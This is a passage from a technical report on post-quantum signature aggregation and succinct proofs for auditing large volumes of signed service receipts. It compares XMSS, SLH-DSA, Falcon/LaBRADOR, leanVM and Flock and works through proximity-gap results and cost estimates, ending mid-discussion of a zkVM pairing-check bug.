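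Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but resists attacks by quantum ones. Much of the work on combining post-quantum signatures comes from blockchain developers, whose systems face the same threat. Baird (2026) reports in *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* that these developers are setting timelines for migrating to post-quantum cryptography while security agencies warn of new cryptographic breakthroughs.

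Post-quantum signatures are large. The Falcon sizes below come from Pan (2025) in *Road to Beam Chain*, the XMSS sizes from Shukla and colleagues, and the SLH-DSA sizes from *Post-quantum signature schemes*.

| Scheme | One signature | 100 million signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (not post-quantum) | 64 bytes | 6.4 GB |
| Falcon-512 | 666 bytes | 67 GB |
| XMSS, in Ethereum's version | 1.17 KiB | 120 GB |
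| SLH-DSA | 7,856 to 49,856 bytes | 786 GB to 5 TB |

According to Ethereum's *SNARK-Based Aggregation*, no known post-quantum scheme allows signatures to be combined by simple addition, as BLS does. An aggregator therefore has to check the signatures and prove that it did.

### Signatures made from hash chains

Falcon relies on lattices, while XMSS and SLH-DSA rely only on a hash function. To see how a hash can sign something, write $H^k(s)$ for $H$ applied $k$ times to $s$, and suppose the message is a single number $m$ from 0 to 7. The signer picks two secrets, $s$ and $t$, and publishes $H^7(s)$ and $H^7(t)$. The signature on $m$ is the pair

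$$H^m(s), \quad H^{7-m}(t).$$

For $m = 3$, the verifier hashes the first value four more times and the second value three more times, and checks that both reach the published values.

The second chain prevents forgeries. Anyone can turn $H^3(s)$ into $H^5(s)$ by hashing twice, but a signature on 5 must also include $H^2(t)$, and the signature on 3 contains only $H^4(t)$. Computing $H^2(t)$ from $H^4(t)$ would require running the hash backwards. To sign a real message, the signer hashes it, splits the result into dozens of small numbers and uses one chain for each, plus a few chains for a checksum that serves the same purpose as the second chain.

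Such a key is safe for only one message. If the signer signs both 3 and 5 with it, an attacker gets $H^3(s)$ from the first signature and $H^2(t)$ from the second. Hashing each once gives $H^4(s)$ and $H^3(t)$, which is a valid signature on 4.

XMSS (the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme) solves this by putting many one-time keys under a Merkle tree and using the root as the public key. The $i$-th signature contains the chain values for the $i$-th one-time key and the Merkle path from that key to the root. leanSig is a variant designed for Ethereum. Project Eleven's *PQ Crypto Registry* describes it as optimised for checking inside a SNARK. Its designers had to balance signature size against verification work, because longer chains mean fewer values to send but more hashes for the proof to cover.

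### What XMSS asks of a busy agent

A tree with $2^{20}$ one-time keys allows about a million signatures. A gateway that signs 100,000 receipts a day would use it up in about ten days. A larger tree lasts longer, but the signer has to generate every one-time key to compute the root.

The signer also has to keep track of which one-time keys it has used. If a gateway crashes and restarts from an old backup, or if two copies of it run with the same key, it can sign two different receipts with the same one-time key. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* explains that Ethereum's validators largely avoid this because they sign exactly once per epoch, so the clock determines which one-time key comes next.

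An operator could copy that arrangement by having the gateway collect receipts for one second, put them in a Merkle tree and sign the root with the one-time key for that second. A tree with $2^{25}$ one-time keys would last 388 days regardless of traffic, and the gateway would make 86,400 signatures a day instead of one for every receipt. But each receipt would wait up to a second and need a Merkle path to the signed root. Parallel copies of the gateway would still need separate keys.

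SLH-DSA, the standardised form of SPHINCS+, does not require the signer to keep track of past signatures. It has so many keys that the signer can choose among them at random, and the keys used on messages stay secure even if they are reused a few times. But verification takes about ten times as many hashes as with XMSS, and signing is slow. In the benchmarks in *Post-quantum signature schemes*, the variant with the shortest signatures took 137 milliseconds to sign with SHA-2. The example fleet averages 1,157 receipts a second, so signing each one separately would take about 159 processor cores. A faster variant took 6.6 milliseconds, but its signatures are 17,088 bytes long.

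### Testing codewords at random points

For an audit to be post-quantum, its proof must also resist quantum attacks. In the hash-based proofs used by recursive zkVMs, the prover commits to polynomials with Merkle trees. A Merkle root fixes a list of values but doesn't restrict what they are. The verifier's tests only work if the values come from a polynomial of limited degree, so the prover has to show that too.

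The prover first evaluates a polynomial with $k$ coefficients at $n > k$ points. The resulting list of values is a Reed–Solomon codeword with rate $\rho = k/n$. Two different codewords agree at fewer than $k$ points. At a rate of 1/2, they therefore differ in more than half of their positions, so a few random checks can easily expose cheating.

The test works by repeatedly halving the polynomial. Take arithmetic modulo 17, the points 1, 4, 16 and 13, and the polynomial $f(X) = 3 + 2X$. The codeword is (5, 11, 1, 12). The points form pairs $x$ and $-x$, because 16 is $-1$ and 13 is $-4$. After the prover has committed to the list, a hash gives a random $r$, and the prover merges the two values in each pair:

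$$f'(x^2) = \frac{f(x) + f(-x)}{2} + r \cdot \frac{f(x) - f(-x)}{2x}.$$

The first fraction keeps the even powers of the polynomial and the second keeps the odd ones, so the new polynomial has half as many coefficients and is evaluated at half as many points. With $r = 5$, both pairs give 13, and the new list (13, 13) is constant, as it should be. If the prover had put 12 instead of 11 at the point 4, the second pair would have given 12 and the new list would not have been constant.

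For a long codeword, the prover keeps merging, committing to each new list, until the polynomial is short enough to send in full. The verifier then picks random positions in the original list and follows them through the rounds, checking the Merkle paths and the merging formula in each round.

This basic version is called FRI. leanVM, Ethereum's prover for hash-based signatures, uses a newer method called WHIR, which Arnon, Chiesa, Fenzi and Yogev published in 2025. WHIR shrinks the polynomial faster than the list of points, so the rate falls each round. This makes errors easier to catch, and the verifier can check fewer positions. WHIR also checks the polynomial's value at the verifier's chosen point as part of the same test.

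The verifier has to rule out lists that are far from every codeword. None of these tests shows that every value is correct, and a list with one wrong value in a million will usually pass. This does no harm because the list is still close to only one codeword, and that codeword determines the polynomial.

### The proximity gaps conjecture

If a list differs from every codeword in at least a fraction $\delta$ of its positions, $t$ random checks all miss the errors with probability at most $(1-\delta)^t$. A larger $\delta$ means fewer checks are needed, which shortens the proof because each check adds values and a Merkle path.

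Merging two lists $f$ and $g$ that are both far from any codeword might produce a list that is close to one, which would hide the errors. A proximity gap theorem guarantees that this is rare. In its usual form, if $f + zg$ is within distance $\delta$ of a codeword for more than a tiny share of the possible $z$, then $f$ and $g$ each match a codeword on the same large set of positions.

Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues proved this for distances up to $1 - \sqrt{\rho}$, the Johnson radius. As *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (2026) recounts, their proof used a decoding algorithm that reaches only that far. The proximity gaps conjecture held that the same is true up to $1 - \rho$, a limit called capacity. For a rate of 1/2, the Johnson radius is 29% and capacity is 50%. To bring the chance of missing the errors down to $2^{-128}$, the verifier needs

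$$\rho^{t/2} = 2^{-128} \;\Rightarrow\; t = 256 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho^{t} = 2^{-128} \;\Rightarrow\; t = 128$$

checks, using the theorem on the left or the conjecture on the right. Developers who accept the conjecture can therefore make proofs about half as long.

Researchers began to find counterexamples near capacity in 2025. In April 2026, Kambiré completed a proof, sketched by Krachun and Kazanin, that the property fails for one family of codes at a distance from capacity proportional to $1/\log n$ (*Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields*). So the conjecture is false if it has to hold up to capacity.

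A slightly weaker version turned out to be true. In January, *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed-Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proved it for a related type of code. In September, *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (2026) gave an efficient algorithm for finding codewords well beyond the Johnson radius, which coding theorists had sought for decades. Jeronimo (2026) built on this in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed-Solomon Codes* to prove proximity gaps over prime fields at any fixed distance below capacity. This doesn't contradict Kambiré's result, because the failures it describes move closer to capacity as the codes get longer.

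Jeronimo's theorem does not yet justify short proofs in practice. It bounds the share of bad values of $z$ by $n^C/q$, where $q$ is the size of the field and $C$ depends on the distance from capacity. If $C$ were 5, a codeword of length $n = 2^{20}$ would need a field of about $2^{228}$ elements to reach 128-bit security. Jeronimo does not claim that the real constants are practical.

Binary fields, whose elements are strings of bits, behave differently. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dao, Kominers, Thaler and Zheng ruled out any general bound of this form beyond the Johnson radius on some binary domains. The paper adds that leanVM now uses a 192-bit binary field, so its developers cannot simply apply Jeronimo's result.

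The distinction between "proven" and "conjectured" security in benchmarks usually concerns this step. A "proven" proof makes enough checks for the theorem to cover it, while a "conjectured" one makes fewer. The counterexamples don't show how to forge real proofs, but an auditor should still ask for the proven kind, because an audit file has to last for years and the conjectured kind saves little space (roughly 100 to 160 KiB in leanVM's benchmarks).

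Even within the Johnson radius, the security guaranteed by the standard theorem falls as codewords get longer, because its error is about $n/q$. With $2^{20}$ values and a 128-bit field, the error is about $2^{-108}$. Chiesa and colleagues show how to recover most of the loss by having the verifier multiply $g$ by $\alpha + \beta x$, which varies with the position $x$, instead of by a single random number. In the same example, the error falls to about $2^{-122}$. This might let leanVM use a 128-bit field, where arithmetic is faster than in its current 192-bit one.

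### leanVM

leanVM is a minimal zkVM for combining hash-based signatures. Its developers publish benchmarks from an Apple M4 Max laptop, without using the graphics chip. In the mid-2026 version of leanEthereum's *leanVM*, a batch of 1,550 XMSS signatures gave these results:

| Security | Rate 1/2 | Rate 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | 1,426 signatures a second, 327 KiB | 1,027 signatures a second, 220 KiB |
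| Conjectured | 1,481 signatures a second, 171 KiB | 1,049 signatures a second, 122 KiB |

A lower rate makes the codewords longer, so the prover has more to compute, but each check catches more errors and the proof is shorter. Not relying on the conjecture barely reduces speed.

leanVM can also merge its own proofs. In a slightly older version, leanEthereum merged four proofs of 700 signatures each in 1.02 seconds, or 0.26 seconds per proof, and the result was 206 KiB. The later version of *leanVM* took 0.22 seconds to process a single proof at rate 1/2.

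Proof size grows slowly with the number of signatures. Shukla and colleagues report proofs of about 185 KiB for 125 signatures and 227 KiB for 1,000. The signatures themselves would take up 146 KiB and 1,170 KiB, so an aggregator with only a hundred or so would do better to send them without an aggregate proof.

At 1,426 signatures a second, the laptop would need 19.5 hours to process 100 million individually signed receipts. If a single gateway signed one Merkle root per second instead, the day's 86,400 signatures would take about a minute, and hashing the receipts into Merkle trees would take most of the time.

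These speeds are for the mid-2026 version of leanVM, which worked in the prime field KoalaBear. Its developers have since changed that design. The mid-2026 version also fell slightly short of the usual security target, which is 128 bits against ordinary computers and 64 against quantum ones. leanEthereum estimates that its XMSS signatures provide about 124 and 62 bits. The quantum figures are half as large because a quantum search needs only about the square root of the number of attempts. Longer hashes would close the gap, but the developers would then have to lengthen the hash chains from 8 to 16 to keep each signature within one network packet.

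### Flock and the move away from Poseidon

Almost all the computation in proving that a hash-based signature is valid goes into proving its hashes. leanSig kept this computation small by using Poseidon2, a circuit-friendly hash function built from additions and multiplications in a prime field.

In August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation moved away from Poseidon. The aggregation software now uses BLAKE2s, a conventional hash function, for its digests, and *EIP-8288* (Buterin and Coratger, 2026) names BLAKE3 as the leading choice to replace it.

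The cryptographer Rothblum gives two reasons to avoid hash functions like Poseidon. These functions have had far less testing than SHA-256, and the algebraic structure that makes them efficient to prove has repeatedly helped attackers. They also tie an application to one field. If the proof system later changes fields, as leanVM did, everyone who signs with the hash has to switch or accept slower proofs.

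Conventional hashes became a realistic alternative because proving them got much faster. Flock, which Rothblum developed in 2026 with Benedikt Bünz and William Wang, is a SNARK for large batches of the same bit-level circuit. SHA-256 mixes bits mainly with AND and XOR. In a prime field, the XOR of two bits is $a + b - 2ab$, which takes a multiplication, but in a binary field it is $a + b$, so only the ANDs need multiplications. Because every hash in a batch goes through the same circuit, Flock can also omit the machinery that a zkVM uses to track memory, and the verifier's work depends on one copy of the circuit even if the batch contains millions.

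On one core of an M4 Max, Flock proved:

| Hash function | Hashes of one block per second |
|---|---|
| BLAKE3 | 82,100 |
| SHA-256 | 42,100 |
| Keccak | 30,700 |

On ten cores, it proved more than 660,000 BLAKE3 hashes a second. For SHA-256, it was about 8.4 times as fast as Binius64, the previous leader.

Proving took roughly 170 times as long as computing the hashes for SHA-256 and 245 times as long for Keccak. Rothblum puts the overhead of general-purpose zkVMs at 10,000 to a million times. The first two figures somewhat understate Flock's overhead, because the baseline computed hashes one at a time and did not use the chip's special instructions for SHA-256 and SHA-3.

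This lets the fleet's services keep signing with SHA-256, which was an obstacle for the Groth16 methods. A 467-byte receipt fills eight SHA-256 blocks, so a day's receipts fill 800 million blocks. One core would prove them in about 5.3 hours.

A signature of the kind proposed for Ethereum takes about 160 hashes to check, so Rothblum estimates that ten cores could prove the hashing for roughly 4,000 signatures a second. That is almost three times leanVM's mid-2026 speed, but the estimate covers only the hashing. Flock is a research prototype, and Rothblum advises against using it in production. Its 128-bit field also provides well under 128 bits of security under the standard proximity theorem. Chiesa and colleagues developed their method partly to close this gap.

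### Falcon signatures and lattice proofs

Lattice-based schemes are another option, with smaller signatures and proofs. Blockstream's *lattice signatures for bitcoin* reviews three such schemes and gives the smallest combined size of a signature and public key as under 1.6 kilobytes.

A Falcon signature consists of two polynomials $s_1$ and $s_2$ with small coefficients that satisfy

$$s_1 + s_2 h = H(m),$$

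where $h$ is the public key and $H$ hashes the message to a polynomial. Without the requirement that the coefficients be small, anyone could solve this equation. LaBRADOR, a proof system from 2023, handles statements of exactly this type. The prover commits to all the signatures with a lattice-based commitment, sends a short random summary to show that the coefficients are small, and combines the equations with random weights. This leaves a smaller statement of the same kind, so the prover can repeat the procedure until almost nothing remains. The verifier computes $H(m)$ itself, which means that the prover does not have to prove any hashing of messages.

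Several researchers had suggested using LaBRADOR to combine Falcon signatures before Aardal, Aranha and colleagues (2024) worked out the details and proved the combination secure. In the benchmarks in *Lattice-based signature aggregation*, the proof for 10,000 signatures was about 74 kilobytes. That is ninety times smaller than the signatures and a quarter of the roughly 300 kilobytes that hash-based methods need. According to a reply to *Revisiting Falcon signature aggregation for PQ mempools*, a LaBRADOR proof saves space for about 100 signatures or more if the verifier already has the public keys.

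LaBRADOR's weak point is verification, which takes time proportional to the number of signatures, according to a commenter on *Falcon as an Ethereum Transaction Signature*. In a16z crypto's terms, the proof is succinct but not work-saving. The auditor also still needs every message, so using LaBRADOR for the fleet would shorten the download without protecting any customer data. Checking Falcon signatures directly is already quick, taking about an hour for 100 million at the 27,933 a second in Pan's figures. LaBRADOR on its own is therefore better suited to saving bandwidth between computers that need the messages anyway.

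a16z crypto's researchers released Aerie in October 2026 to make this practical for blockchains. It combines Falcon signatures at speeds suited to a set of validators as large as Ethereum's, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Aerie*. A lattice-based audit could also use a general proof system, which can check the policy as well as the signatures. a16z crypto's Lattice Jolt, a version of its zkVM with lattice-based commitments, targets 128-bit security and relies on an assumption from the same family as the new government standards for signatures and key exchange.

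The choice between hash-based and lattice schemes depends partly on which assumption an auditor expects to hold longer. Hash-based schemes need only a secure hash function, which developers can replace if it breaks, while lattice schemes need particular mathematical problems to stay hard. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that an AI model working with one researcher had effectively halved the key strength of Hawk, one of the three schemes in Blockstream's review. Hawk's designers withdrew it a day later. The attack does not apply to Falcon, which relies on a different problem, but Hawk had survived two years of expert review. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin backed hash-based schemes in October but left open the option of using lattices later, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan*.

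### EIP-8288 and who does the proving

EIP-8288, which Buterin wrote with Thomas Coratger, is a draft proposal for combining the signatures on Ethereum's transactions. Each transaction lists the signatures it depends on, giving a hash of the signed data and the signer's key for each. Once a second, every participating node makes one proof for all the valid transactions it knows about, merging in proofs from other nodes and dropping transactions that have expired. Whoever builds the next block does the same for the transactions in it. The block then needs only one proof of at most 1 MiB instead of thousands of signatures of 2 to 3 kilobytes each.

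An audit could reuse most of this design, but the proof would also have to match the published log and its number of receipts. The design lets an aggregator drop entries, which is safe on a blockchain because every node can recompute the list from the transactions in the block. In an audit, the aggregator could use this feature to drop agent C's payment of 1,200 euros.

For transactions, Buterin and Coratger chose leanSPHINCS, which does not require signers to keep track of used keys. Validators can use XMSS because the protocol already limits them to one signature per slot. Ordinary users have no such limit, and neither does a tool that signs each receipt as it comes in.

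Much of the draft is still open. It reserves a place for transactions that carry their own proofs but treats them as invalid for now. The hash function for the list of signatures and the verification key for the combined proof are undecided. Fees are fixed but may later vary with proof size, and there is no reference implementation. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's EIP-8288 Draft Omits leanPCS From Signature Plan* (2026) notes that the draft also omits leanPCS, another technique that might reduce the data load. The developers are still formally verifying the underlying software.

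Buterin and Coratger say their scheme adds no new pressure towards centralisation beyond what Ethereum's planned inclusion lists create. Shukla and colleagues, whose companion draft covers validators' votes, are more worried. Combining 1,000 signatures took 11 seconds on a machine with two cores and 2.6 seconds on one with 16, and an Ethereum aggregator has to finish within part of a 12-second slot. Home computers may be too slow, and the protocol currently pays aggregators nothing. If only a few well-equipped operators aggregate votes, they cannot forge any, but they can leave some out or stop aggregation. Shukla and colleagues recommend running several independent aggregators and ensuring that verification takes little computation for everyone else.

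An audit can take hours rather than seconds, so slow hardware is much less of a barrier. Access to the data is more likely to be the obstacle. If only the operator holds the receipts and it refuses to prove them, nobody else can, however much hardware they have.

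## Comparing the methods and working out the cost

The figures in this table come from different tests on different machines. They show large differences between methods but can't rank close competitors.

| Method | Proving | Proof size | Verifying | Trusted setup | Resists quantum attack | What it can combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS signatures | One point addition per signature | 96 bytes in Ethereum's version | 2 pairings for a shared message, otherwise about one per key or message | No | No | BLS signatures |
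| SnarkPack | 8.7 s for 8,192 proofs on 32 cores | 40 KB | 33 ms | Yes | No | Groth16 proofs of one circuit |
| Hekaton | Under an hour for 34 billion gates on a cluster | 32 KB | 83 ms | Yes | No | Linked parts of one large computation |
| Nova | 1 s per million constraints on 16 cores, then 25 s | 8–9 KB | Grows with the size of one step | No | No | Steps of one circuit |
| LaBRADOR | Grows with the number of signatures | 74 KB for 10,000 signatures | 2.65 s for 10,000 signatures | No | Yes | Falcon signatures on messages the verifier has |
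| leanVM | 1,426 signatures a second on a laptop | 199–327 KiB | Under 0.22 s | No | Yes | XMSS signatures and leanVM's own proofs |
| General zkVM | 2 million processor cycles a second on a laptop | Under 100 KB to about 600 KB | About 14 ms | Only with a Groth16 wrapper | Yes, without that wrapper | Anything a program can check |

LaBRADOR's verifying time comes from a comment on *Lattice-based signature aggregation*. leanEthereum lists no verifying time for leanVM, but its laptop proved a whole verification in 0.22 seconds, so running the verifier alone must take less. The zkVM row combines the speed of a16z crypto's Lattice Jolt with the 14 milliseconds it took to verify a RISC Zero proof in Binding Agent ID's tests.

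BLS suits an audit in which many parties sign the same statement, such as customers confirming a log's root. An operator with thousands of Groth16 leaf proofs can hire a contractor to combine them with SnarkPack, or with the slower Mira if the circuits differ. Hekaton needs a cluster and a rule that rarely changes. Nova suits a single operator that extends a proof of its own stream of receipts as they arrive.

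LaBRADOR saves bandwidth for parties that read every message anyway, but it makes verification slower. At 2.65 seconds per 10,000 signatures, verifying proofs for 100 million would take 7.4 hours, while checking the Falcon signatures directly takes about one hour. leanVM suits a file that must last for decades, provided the receipts carry hash-based signatures. A general zkVM is the best choice when the policy changes often or the evidence includes hardware quotes.

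The choice of zkVM affects the security margin as well as the proof size. a16z crypto estimates that a hash-based proof of a billion-step computation over a 128-bit field loses about 30 bits of security, while Lattice Jolt's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

### A day's receipts in leanVM

Suppose the fleet's 100 million receipts each carry an XMSS signature. At leanVM's mid-2026 speed of 1,426 signatures a second, the test laptop would need 19.5 hours to make the leaf proofs. With 1,550 signatures in each, as in the benchmark, there are 64,517 of them. Merging them in groups of four takes eight rounds:

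$$64{,}517 \to 16{,}130 \to 4{,}033 \to 1{,}009 \to 253 \to 64 \to 16 \to 4 \to 1.$$

That makes 21,510 merges. A four-way merge took leanEthereum 1.04 seconds, so merging adds 6.2 hours and brings the total to 25.7. The final proof is about 293 KiB. At the lower rate of 1/4, the leaves take 27 hours and the merges 5.2, and the final proof shrinks to about 199 KiB. (leanEthereum timed merges of proofs that covered 700 signatures each, so the time for larger leaves may differ a little.)

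One laptop would fall 1.7 hours further behind every day, but two would keep up. The audit relation sorts receipts by agent, so the aggregator cannot fill its batches until the day is over. Four laptops that start at midnight would finish at about 6:30 a.m.

Using several machines works better than buying one very large one. At an Ethereum developers' call, a participant presented leanVM benchmarks and recommended at most 16 to 32 cores per machine (*Post-Quantum (PQ) Interop #38, May 6, 2026*).

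### How large the signatures are

Reports differ on how much data the 293 KiB replaces. *以太坊leanVM完成形式化驗證 後量子轉型目標提前至2028年底* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, gives about 3,000 bytes per signature, which would total 300 gigabytes a day. Project Eleven's *leanSig* lists 2,240 to 2,688 bytes. Both figures are too high for the signatures that leanEthereum timed.

Ethereum's researchers are weighing two versions of the scheme, which Wagner compares in *Comparing XMSS Parameters (conservative vs subMTU)*. In the smaller version, each signature takes 1.14 KiB and fits into a single network packet, and the fleet's signatures take up 117 gigabytes a day. In the conservative version, each signature takes 2.39 KiB, for a total of 245 gigabytes a day. leanVM's benchmarks use the smaller version.

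The small version also has a much weaker security proof:

| Version | Proven security against ordinary / quantum computers | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 78 / 13 bits | 120 / 54 bits |
| Conservative | 135 / 64 bits | 137 / 66 bits |

The low numbers reflect what the existing proof can rule out, not an actual attack. The optimistic column assumes a tighter proof that nobody has written down in full. Wagner argues for a safety margin mainly because Poseidon, the hash function assumed here, has algebraic structure. Wagner would find the small version more reasonable with a hash function like BLAKE3.

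An operator whose records must stay convincing for decades should plan for the conservative version. Its hashes are twice as long, so proving will probably be slower than 1,426 signatures a second.

### The other conditions

leanVM's benchmark covers only signatures. The audit relation also requires registered keys, a complete log, correct order and a policy check, and most of the work in proving these is hashing. Flock's speed of 42,100 SHA-256 blocks a second on one core gives an estimate:

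| Work for each receipt | SHA-256 blocks | Time for 100 million on one core |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the log's Merkle tree | 2 | 1.3 hours |
| Hash a receipt of 467 bytes | 8 | 5.3 hours |
| Hash a receipt of 1 KiB | 17 | 11.2 hours |
| Follow two Merkle paths of 27 steps | 108 | 71 hours |
| Hash 10 KiB of underlying data | 161 | 106 hours |

SHA-256 pads its input, so a 1 KiB receipt fills 17 blocks of 64 bytes instead of 16, and two joined 32-byte hashes fill two blocks instead of one.

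The two paths would connect each receipt to the log and its key to the registry. Checking both takes 54 hashes, about a third of the roughly 160 in a signature check. With Wagner's parameters, a small signature has 42 hash chains of seven steps each. The signer retries until the 42 numbers that encode the message add up to 184, which removes the need for a separate checksum. The verifier then needs $42 \cdot 7 - 184 = 110$ hashes to complete the chains and 32 more to follow a Merkle path, which together make up 142 of the roughly 160.

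An aggregator can avoid nearly all the path hashing by rebuilding the log's tree once, as described earlier, and by looking up fewer keys. The sorted list puts each agent's receipts next to each other, so the proof needs to look up an agent's key only once per batch in which it appears. With 10,000 agents, this takes at most about 74,500 lookups of 14 steps each, or about one million hashes for the day.

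Hashing the underlying data is harder to avoid. Hashing a 10 KiB document for each call's policy check takes about as many hashes as checking the signature, and agents often handle longer files. For a payment order, the designer can reduce this work by having the service sign a Merkle root over the order's fields instead of one hash of the whole order, so that the proof opens only the amount.

For 467-byte receipts and a rebuilt log, the hashing comes to 6.6 core-hours, which is small compared with leanVM's 25.7 hours on a whole laptop. But leanVM and Flock are separate programs, so the aggregator would have to link their proofs by recursion, and these figures don't include that work.

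### What direct verification costs

The obvious alternative is to give the auditor the receipts. Most receipts today would carry ordinary signatures such as Ed25519, and the time to check those depends heavily on the software:

| Software | Time per signature on one core | 100 million on eight cores |
|---|---|---|
| Figuera's receipt prototype | 280 µs | 58 minutes |
| Mysten Labs' library | 56 µs | 12 minutes |
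| narya-ed25519 | About 8 µs | 100 seconds |

The second row comes from *Verify/Ed25519 (History)*, a page of benchmark results from the blockchain company Mysten Labs. The third row uses an estimate from July 2026, when an engineer who reviewed the narya-ed25519 library said that about eight parallel processes could check a million Solana transactions a second, instead of the 72 needed before (Solana Compass' *Overclock Validator's narya-ed25519 Cuts Solana Signature-Verify Tile Count*). The table assumes one core per process and one signature per transaction.

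XMSS signatures are quick to check directly as well. Flock's overhead of about 170 times for SHA-256 implies that one core can compute roughly 7 million blocks a second without proving anything. At 160 blocks per signature, that core would check 100 million signatures in about 37 minutes.

Proving therefore saves computation only if many parties want to check. The aggregator's 25.7 laptop-hours equal about 130 direct checks with Mysten Labs' library on eight cores, or more than 900 with narya-ed25519. A company with several hundred customers falls between those numbers, so even there proving could save little computation or use more than direct checking.

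Bandwidth is a stronger reason. Sending 47 gigabytes of receipts to each of 500 recipients uses 23.5 terabytes a day, while sending 500 copies of the proof uses about 150 megabytes. At 100 megabits a second, each recipient would spend more than an hour downloading the receipts and perhaps 12 minutes checking them.

Confidentiality can be reason enough to use a proof even with one auditor, but the proof then has to be zero-knowledge, which may require more computation. Lattice Jolt was not yet zero-knowledge when a16z crypto released it, and the company promised a separate paper on adding that feature.

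### Proving the models' replies

Receipts take little computation to prove compared with the models' own work. Suppose each of the 100 million calls involves one model request that fills FlashProve's 1,024-token window. At 110 tokens a second on one H100, proving them all takes

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000 \cdot 1{,}024}{110} \approx 931 \text{ million seconds} \approx 259{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

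About 10,800 H100s would have to run all day. Without proofs, roughly 150 could process the same requests, based on the 72-fold overhead that Pogorelec reports. Each dollar of hourly rent per H100 adds $259,000 to the daily bill. At an assumed rent of $2 to $4 an hour, the operator would pay between $520,000 and $1.03 million a day, or about half a cent to one cent per request.

The proofs would fill 1.9 petabytes, and sending them to one auditor within a day would require a 174-gigabit-per-second connection. One thread verifies a proof in 21 seconds, while 24 threads working on the same proof take 17 seconds, so the auditor would finish sooner by giving each thread its own proof. Verifying them all in a day would still take about 24,300 threads.

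Recursion would make the proof file smaller but would not reduce the total computation. If a purpose-built circuit could prove FlashProve's verifier with 250 times the computation needed to run it, which is about what Flock achieves for hashes, merging each proof would take almost 1.5 core-hours. Merging a day's worth would occupy six million cores. Proving a randomly chosen one in 10,000 requests takes 26 GPU-hours and produces 188 gigabytes of proofs.

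### Why overheads range from 70 to a million

Rothblum's range for general zkVMs is 10,000 to a million, but the lower end is recent. Before Lattice Jolt, a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* put Jolt at just under 100,000 and other zkVMs at around a million.

Most of the gap between zkVMs and specialised provers comes from the zkVM's generality. At every step, a zkVM has to prove that the processor fetched the right instruction, read the right registers, computed the right result and left the rest of the memory unchanged, whereas a circuit for SHA-256 proves only the hash. The simple processor inside a zkVM also usually handles values one by one, while an ordinary processor can apply one instruction to many values at once.

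Much of Flock's speed on hashes comes from using a binary field, but a16z crypto points out that ordinary multiplications take a lot of computation to prove in such a field.

Language models are easier to prove because they consist largely of matrix multiplications, which take less work to check than to compute. A verifier can check that $AB = C$ for $n \times n$ matrices by picking a random vector $r$ and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, while computing $AB$ in the usual way takes $n^3$. Provers for language models build on the same idea, which helps explain how FlashProve's overhead can be below 100.

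Many zkVMs narrow the gap with precompiles, special circuits for common operations such as hashing, but they can still be slow. In *Benchmarking SLH-DSA STARK Aggregation*, remix7531 (2026) used RISC Zero with a SHA-256 precompile to prove one SLH-DSA signature, which took 4.1 seconds on an RTX 5090 and more than 14 minutes on a laptop's processor. leanVM proves over a thousand XMSS signatures a second on a laptop, though each needs about a tenth as many hashes, leanVM's laptop is faster, and the RISC Zero time includes all the fixed overhead for a single signature.

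The spread in overhead matters for the fleet because its services now sign with Ed25519, which leanVM's benchmark does not cover. Checking the day's signatures with Mysten Labs' library takes 94 minutes on one core. Proving that check would keep about 650 cores busy all day at an overhead of 10,000 times, or about 65,000 cores at a million times. *Block-wide Signature Aggregation via SNARKs*, a post about the same problem in Bitcoin, lists the choice between a virtual machine and a circuit first among its design decisions.

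### Which assumptions matter most

The number of signatures matters more than the choice of prover. Having one gateway sign a Merkle root every second, as described earlier, cuts the 19.5 hours to about a minute, but the auditor then relies on the gateway's key instead of the keys of the services that received the calls. Saving a few laptops is not a good enough reason for an operator to make that change.

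The next factor is the amount of underlying data. At 10 KiB per call, the policy check needs 16 times as much hashing as the rest of the log, and at 100 KiB it needs about 160 times as much. An operator can measure the average length of its payment orders and emails before it writes any proof software.

The software version affects the result less, but still enough to affect a purchase. The same job takes 28.6 hours instead of 25.7 at the rates in a slightly older version of leanEthereum's benchmarks. In November, 蕃新聞 reported a speed of more than 1,000 signatures a second. At 1,000 a second, the leaf proofs would take 27.8 hours.

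Compiler settings can matter as much as the prover's version. LambdaClass' *ethlambda* describes how an Ethereum client's developers made signature aggregation 3.1 times faster by compiling for processors from 2013 onward instead of using the default setting. Compiling for their machine's exact processor made it only 2.7 times faster, probably because the newer instructions lowered the chip's clock speed.

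## How combined proofs fail and how to check them

If the proof system has a soundness error, an aggregator may be able to fabricate the whole day's record. An auditor who accepted the combined proof has only a file of perhaps 300 kilobytes, which looks the same whether or not the record is real. An auditor who checks receipts one by one with faulty software may also accept false ones, but still has all 47 gigabytes and can check them again once the software works. The soundness error can be small. According to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, a bug in a single folding step of FRI silently invalidates every proof that a zkVM produces.

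After a verifier has accepted a bad zkVM proof, it is hard, and may be impossible, to work out what went wrong. According to zkSecurity, the investigator has only commitments and a few opened values, which usually look like nonsense.

### Missing constraints

A circuit that lacks one equation can accept false values. In the earlier example, leaving out $k(1-k)=0$ let the circuit accept almost any result for 2 + 2. In 2026, the security firm zkSecurity found a gap of this kind in OpenVM, Axiom's zkVM. The gap was in a library that programs running inside OpenVM use to check pairings, so it affected any program that used the library to verify BLS signatures or Groth16 proofs.

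Computing a pairing takes two stages. The first produces a number $f$, and the second raises $f$ to an enormous power. The verifier only wants to know whether the result is 1. Proving the second stage takes too much computation, so OpenVM used a shortcut from a 2024 paper. The prover supplies two extra numbers, $c$ and $u$, and the program checks that

$$f \cdot u = c^{\lambda},$$

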